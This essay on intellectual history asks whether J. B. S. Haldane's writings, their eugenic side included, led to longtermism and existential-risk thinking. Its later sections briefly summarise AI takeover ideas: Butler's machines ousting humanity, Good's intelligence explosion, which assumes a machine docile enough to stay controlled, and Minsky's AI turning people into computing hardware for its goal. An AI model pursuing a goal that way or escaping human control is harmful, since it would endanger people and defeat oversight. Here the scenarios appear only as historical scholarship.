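Haldane moved further from the eugenics movement in the 1930s, as Nazi Germany introduced compulsory sterilisation. In *Heredity and Politics* (1938) he argued against such laws and against Nazi theories of race. He still hoped to improve humanity genetically. In 1939 he and other geneticists signed a statement that put social reform first, on the ground that nobody can compare people's inherited qualities until they have roughly equal opportunities.

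Moynihan does not appear to have published a reply to Harper. His best defence would be that "eugenics" now brings to mind forced sterilisation and Nazi race laws, both of which Haldane opposed, and that "redirecting our own evolution" is close to Haldane's language. But Haldane put "eugenics" in the title of his essay, and Moynihan's phrase leaves out who would do the redirecting and which people would have fewer children.

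"Bioenhancement" is also too broad a term for what Haldane meant. In "Daedalus" he separates selective breeding from the direct improvement of individuals, for instance through their glands, and says that breeding is the more obvious course to a Darwinian. The New Atlantis' *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* describes him as turning to evolution "as a form of salvation". This is literally true of "The Last Judgment", where humans outlive the Earth only through selective breeding. Leaving out eugenics therefore distorts Haldane, because it hides both the method by which he expected humanity to survive and a danger to civilisation that he feared.

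### Eugenicists on the survival of humanity

Harper claims more broadly that human extinction was a favourite subject of the eugenics movement, above all in Britain. He argues that economic anxiety and hostility to immigrants dominated the American movement, while British eugenicists hoped to save the world. The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller wrote in 1924 that humanity's future "has always been precarious", since people might use their knowledge to improve or to ruin themselves. Schiller's book appeared in To-day and To-morrow, the series that began with "Daedalus". Kohlman's *Evangelizing Eugenics* (2018) uses that series as one of its two main sources for how eugenicists in Britain and America taught the public between the wars.

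The biologist Julian Huxley gave the clearest warning in a 1936 lecture, when he said that unless society adopted eugenics widely, "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". Huxley was close to the centre of the science of his day. *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, presents him as the person who combined genetics, eugenics and evolutionary theory.

Some of Harper's other examples concern decline more than human extinction. The geneticist Ronald Fisher asked in 1926 whether eugenics could solve the "decay of civilizations". The physician Charles John Bond spoke in 1928 of "race survival", a phrase that at the time could refer to a nation or a class as easily as to all humanity. Bond saw extinction as a danger to one group, but he also said that people should welcome the extinction of "the degenerate race", by which he meant the poor whom he considered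 unfit.

The examples show that eugenicists made the survival of humanity one of their themes, but not that they invented it. D'Holbach and Odoevsky had written about human extinction long before Galton started the movement. In *Physical Salvation*, Urbanomic's extract from the last chapter of "X-Risk", Moynihan goes back further, to Anton-Wilhelm Amo. Slave traders took Amo from the Gold Coast to Germany as a small child, and he became a philosopher who taught at Halle and Jena. Without a theory of heredity, he linked survival to improvement, writing in 1738 that the purpose of all learning is the self-preservation and perfection of the species as well as of each person.

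The omission weakens Moynihan's account more for the years between Darwin and the Second World War, when he thinks degeneration worried people more than extinction did. Eugenics was the main political programme that grew out of that worry, so without it a reader learns what people feared but not what they proposed to do about it, or to whom. Moynihan's own argument also gave him a reason to include it, since he writes on his last page, quoted in the blog post *Book Review* (2021), that keeping history going means accepting a duty "to learn from our mistakes".

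### An idea's origin and its worth

Some critics go further than Harper and use this history to criticize present-day thinking about the future. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* calls longtermism part of an "eternal return of eugenics". It traces longtermism back to twentieth-century eugenics and points to racist and ableist views among people connected with the movement, including a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996.

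A view's origin alone cannot settle whether it is right. Philosophers call the attempt to refute a belief by its source the genetic fallacy. Fisher developed many of the statistical methods that scientists still use, and his support for eugenics does not make them less valid. Moynihan's own principle, which *Book Review* also quotes, supports this point. He takes the central idea of the Enlightenment to be that a belief is legitimate only if it "has been given a justifying reason". A belief's origin, whether discreditable or respectable, does not change the reasons for holding it.

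An idea's origins can still show where to look for a hidden assumption. People can want to prevent everyone's death without any view about which people are better than others. It is harder to define the loss of long-term potential without such a view, because that involves judging some possible futures, and perhaps some kinds of descendants, as better than others. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the field's dominant approach for this reason. They argue that it defines existential risk by the loss of vast amounts of value and depends on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Haldane based his value judgements partly on heredity, which is a good reason to ask what his successors base theirs on.

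Manheim (2021), in *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, replied to critics of longtermism five days after Harper's review. He calls the racist and eugenic precedents indisputable, but says that the critics examine longtermism's roots and ignore what longtermists do and why. He thinks it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics. He also suspects that many critics would have been even more alarmed if longtermists had discussed those roots and tried to excuse them. Fear of that reaction may explain why a movement keeps quiet about its past, but it is a weak excuse for a historian to do the same.

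Readers of *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition* then argued about present policy. One pointed out that extinction would kill non-white people too, so preventing it benefits them. Another imagined very rich, nearly all white people surviving in bunkers while almost everyone else died. Avoiding extinction is compatible with a very unjust choice of survivors, and Bond's lecture is an example of someone wanting both.

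## Whether Haldane's ideas lead to longtermism and AI risk

Longtermists did not necessarily get an idea from Haldane, even if he had it first. To show that he influenced later writers, a historian needs evidence that they read him and some sign that they used what they read. The evidence is strong for Bernal and weaker for most writers after Bernal.

### Bernal and Stapledon

Bernal names Haldane twice in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He writes that Haldane "so convincingly predicts" that human life will begin in an ectogenetic factory, and he calls changing the germ plasm, the hereditary material, Haldane's favourite method of altering the species. Near the end of the book, he suggests that "the dreams of Daedalus and the doom of Icarus" may both come true, alluding to the titles of Haldane's and Russell's books.

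Bernal mainly used Haldane as a starting point. He thought breeding was slow and that flesh and blood would always limit what it could achieve. In his scheme, people spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons then move the brain into a short cylinder and connect it to artificial organs and senses. Later, electrical links join several brains into a compound mind. Members pass on their memories before they die and new members replace them, so the compound mind would not have to die.

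This mind resembles the super-organism on Venus in Haldane's "The Last Judgment", published two years earlier. Haldane and Bernal also both describe spacecraft that sail on the pressure of sunlight. The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), add that Haldane's division of humanity into separate species influenced Bernal. That is likely, since the two men moved in the same circles. But Bernal does not name "The Last Judgment", and physicists already knew that light exerts pressure, so he may not have taken the sails from Haldane. "The Last Judgment" is therefore a probable source for Bernal's book, not a certain one like "Daedalus".

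In *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon, one of the last humans tells the history of a long succession of human species. The Moon's approach forces one of these species to leave Earth for Venus, where the settlers wipe out the native life. Haldane's "The Last Judgment" also has a narrator from the far future and tells much the same story about the Moon and Venus, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence.

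In his preface, Stapledon thanks three Liverpool professors for help with the science but does not mention Haldane. Bell and Taillandier write that he drew heavily on both Haldane and Bernal, but they do not quote him saying so. The case for Haldane's influence rests on the close likeness between the stories.

Stapledon took the end of a species more seriously than Haldane's narrator did. Haldane's colonists watch the end of the Earth as a minor event. In the preface, Stapledon asks readers to face the possibility that civilisation will collapse and "all its spiritual treasure may be lost irrevocably", which he calls the tragedy of a race.

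### Dyson and Bostrom

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors to use all of its light. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) he wrote that he had taken the idea from Stapledon. He also knew Bernal's book, and in 1972 he gave a lecture in Bernal's honour with the same title as the book. In 1995 he contributed a chapter to a volume of essays on Haldane's "Daedalus", so he read Haldane at some point, but he credited only Stapledon for the solar collectors.

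Bernal had already argued for collecting more sunlight, since even if people used all the solar energy that reaches the Earth, they would waste all but one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Moynihan (2020), in *Greening the Heavens*, puts Bernal and Dyson in a single history of plans to remake the cosmos. He traces the ambition to the Enlightenment hope of turning blind nature into a rational system. His history connects similar ideas without relying on one man having read the other.

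Dyson also worried that intelligence might spread in a harmful form, a possibility that Haldane's narrator, who hopes to fill the galaxy with life, never raises. In a 1964 letter that Moynihan quotes, Dyson wrote that intelligence might spread as scattered groups of philosopher-kings or as "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation". He calculated that such a cancer could cover a galaxy in a few million years.

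Bostrom read Haldane. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) summarises "Daedalus" and says it set off a chain reaction of writing about the future, including work by Bernal and Stapledon. He quotes Haldane's remark that every biological invention first looks like a perversion, and treats it as an early description of what people now call the "yuck factor".

Bostrom's summary is not quite accurate, and it makes "Daedalus" sound more like present-day transhumanism than it is. He says Haldane foresaw the use of genetics to make people taller, healthier and smarter, but Haldane says nothing about height. Haldane credits medicine, rather than breeding, with ending infectious disease, and his two examples of genetic progress are better music and fewer thefts.

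Bostrom wrote this history three years after the paper in which he introduced the term "existential risk". It does not show that Haldane influenced the earlier paper, because anyone researching the origins of transhumanism would have come across him. Bell and Taillandier say that Haldane and Bernal had a huge influence on later futurists, citing the sociologist James Hughes, who in 2004 called transhumanists "descendants of Haldane". This shows that transhumanists claimed Haldane as an ancestor, but they may have done so after forming their views.

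### Why extinction would be bad

Longtermism depends on both a belief that the far future could be vast and a reason to care about it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for caring in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving one per cent could rebuild and human history might have only just begun.

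Parfit said that two groups would agree with him. Utilitarians would count the lost happiness of everyone who would otherwise have lived. Others would care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which extinction would cut short.

The utilitarian reason goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. He also argued that the best population size is the one that maximizes the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. If both claims are true, extinction destroys the value of every happy life that would have followed.

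Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, credit Sidgwick as the first to call extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Sidgwick was discussing a universal refusal to have children rather than a disaster, but the same reasoning applies to both. Parfit cites him for this judgement, so this premise can be traced from Sidgwick to Parfit without Haldane.

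Later writers estimated how many people could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan put the number at 500 trillion more people if humanity lasts another ten million years. A steady population of five billion would produce that many if each person lived for a century. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom supposed that our local group of galaxy clusters contains 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, which gives 10²³ people per century.

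Haldane never makes a calculation like this, and his narrator on Venus rejects its underlying principle, saying that happiness does not add up across people. When Haldane writes in his own voice about what extinction would destroy, he mentions humanity's works and destiny but not the happiness of future people. This is closer to Parfit's second reason. Bernal held a similar view and expected the people of the future to discover that "happiness is not an end of life".

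Haldane shares the longtermist habit of judging disasters on a very long timescale. In "Daedalus" he says that if another world war delayed world government by a couple of thousand years, a student of geology would find the delay negligible. Bostrom similarly calls wars and epidemics "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase Beard and Torres borrow for their title. But Haldane adds that people can keep up such a broad view only "for short periods", and he does not say they have a duty to try.

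Bernal was further from present-day thinking about risk. He expected our successors to face greater dangers as their knowledge grew, because "knowing more and wanting more they will dare more" and so risk their own destruction. He did not propose to reduce this risk, and he called such daring the essential quality of life.

According to Beard and Torres, Bostrom's idea of existential risk rests on transhumanism and on total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of well-being. Haldane belongs to the history of transhumanism, to which he contributed a picture of what humanity might become. The argument that extinction is worst because of the number of lives it prevents came from Sidgwick.

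Haldane was not the first scientist to think about humanity's future in geological time, either. Moynihan has called the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin an important precursor of longtermism. Nineteenth-century physicists had argued that the Sun would run down soon by geological standards, leaving humanity a fairly short future. Chamberlin disputed their reasoning, and in a 1909 address on "the future opportunities of our race" he argued that the Earth would probably stay habitable for tens of millions of years. This was fourteen years before Haldane read "Daedalus" to the Heretics.

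### Machines in "Daedalus"

On the opening pages of "Daedalus", Haldane asks whether Samuel Butler was right to imagine people becoming parasites of machinery, which would take over one human activity after another and finally oust man "from the mastery of this planet".

Butler had set out the idea in an 1863 essay, "Darwin among the Machines", which Beard and Torres identify as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and plants. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he added that machines could reproduce with human help, as clover does with the help of bees. In Butler's account, people lose control because they depend on machines and keep improving them, so the machines do not need to outwit anyone.

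Haldane says that a survey of science may throw some light on Butler's question, but he never returns to it. He discusses industry only in terms of strikes and how to keep production steady when a stoppage in one trade can paralyse a dozen others. He considers H. G. Wells a generation out of date for looking mainly to physics and chemistry, since the centre of scientific interest had moved to biology. He thought it might be somewhere else in another generation, and Alan Turing published his paper on whether machines can think twenty-seven years later.

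Bernal came slightly closer to the subject. He thought synthetic parts could replace brain cells without interrupting a person's consciousness. But the minds in his book all begin as human ones. He expected artificial life to serve people, and to evolve freely only in experiments.

The danger Bernal did foresee came from altered humans. They might have to reduce the number of ordinary people "in self-defence", or they might move into space and keep the Earth as a human zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants would not know it was one. He thought the second outcome ought to please both sides. This only resembles the concern of people who worry about AI, who also fear more capable successors with purposes of their own.

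The main modern argument about AI came from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

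Moynihan's timeline goes from Good to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. In an example that Moynihan dates to 2000, Minsky imagined an AI assigned to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. To get enough computing power, it turns all the available matter in the solar system, including people, into computer hardware. The AI isn't hostile to people, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

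Haldane's essays contain neither of these arguments. Moynihan and Bostrom both give Haldane a prominent place, but neither traces AI risk to him. A separate part of Bostrom's history covers AI, from old stories about artificial servants to Turing, Good and the writer Vernor Vinge.

Haldane is indirectly connected to later work on AI risk through transhumanism, a tradition he helped to start. According to Beard and Torres, transhumanists in the late 1990s were interested in the benefits of new technologies and gradually realized that the same technologies could be catastrophic. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a scenario much like Minsky's, and Beard and Torres say that it echoes the ideas of another transhumanist, Eliezer Yudkowsky. However, these transhumanists' reasons for fearing AI did not come from Haldane.

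### Other histories of the same ideas

Moynihan tells the history of existential risk as a slow discovery. Bell and Taillandier treat much of the same material as a series of political programmes. They describe three changes in transhumanism since the 1920s: its politics moved from socialism to liberalism, its centre moved from Britain to the United States, and computing and AI joined biology as the means of changing humanity.

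According to Bell and Taillandier, Haldane and Bernal thought that humanity could not transform itself without abolishing capitalism, while Bostrom would keep both capitalism and sovereign states. Bostrom does consider a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which might be an AI. This resembles Haldane's hope for a world state, since both men want something strong enough to restrain competing nations. But Bell and Taillandier see more difference than likeness, because they think Bostrom's future would reproduce the existing international order.

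Their approach explains how socialists and libertarians came to share nearly the same hopes for space and the human body, which Moynihan's timeline cannot explain. It is less useful for the history of ideas about extinction, because they choose thinkers for their plans to improve humanity rather than their views on how it might end.

Beard and Torres date existential-risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Moynihan partly agrees, saying that a rigorous framework for the subject appeared only around the millennium. His account differs more from theirs on what came before. Beard and Torres describe two main sources, writers of speculative fiction and scientists worried about the effects of their own work. They include Stapledon but do not mention Haldane in this part of their history.

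It is hard to trace the whole field to Haldane, because part of it came from scientists worried about nuclear weapons. In 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public. In 1955, Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Someone can want to prevent this simply because it would kill everyone now alive, without having any view about colonising the galaxy. Beard and Torres also describe a recent group of researchers who study how global systems fail and take comparatively little interest in ethics. This group's work owes more to disaster studies and environmental science than to transhumanism.

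Moynihan describes people slowly coming to understand a real danger. Harper, whose review had criticised Moynihan for leaving out eugenics, gave a less favourable history in a 2024 essay for *The New York Times*. It argued that the current alarm about extinction, including alarm about AI, repeats a panic of the 1920s, and that such panics come and go, partly expressing the anxieties of elites in times of social change.

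The history of fears about machines gives Harper some support. Butler described the danger in 1863, and the Czech writer Karel Čapek staged a robot revolt in *R.U.R.* in 1921, long before anyone had built an electronic computer. People could clearly fear intelligent machines without evidence that such machines were possible. But Haldane is a poor example of panic, because he thought human extinction improbable.

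People can also have better reasons for a fear than earlier generations had. Good added an argument about self-improvement that Butler lacked. Scientists now know, as Haldane did not, that an asteroid impact caused a mass extinction, and nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. The fact that an earlier generation was also afraid is a reason to examine the argument for each danger separately, instead of treating the growth of concern as evidence of danger, but it does not show that these dangers are imaginary.

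Moynihan's remarks on AI in 2020 were both hopeful and worried. In his timeline he listed "malicious AI" among the ways humanity might die. In *Greening the Heavens* he described AI, gene editing and synthetic biology as starting to remove the boundary between the natural and the artificial. He also wrote that intelligence has "a track record of outpacing the errors of its past".

That record is weak evidence about extinction, because it includes only errors that somebody survived. Bostrom had made this point in 2002. As Bell and Taillandier report his argument, people have learned from wars and natural disasters by trial and error, but they would not have that chance with a technology that could destroy the species.
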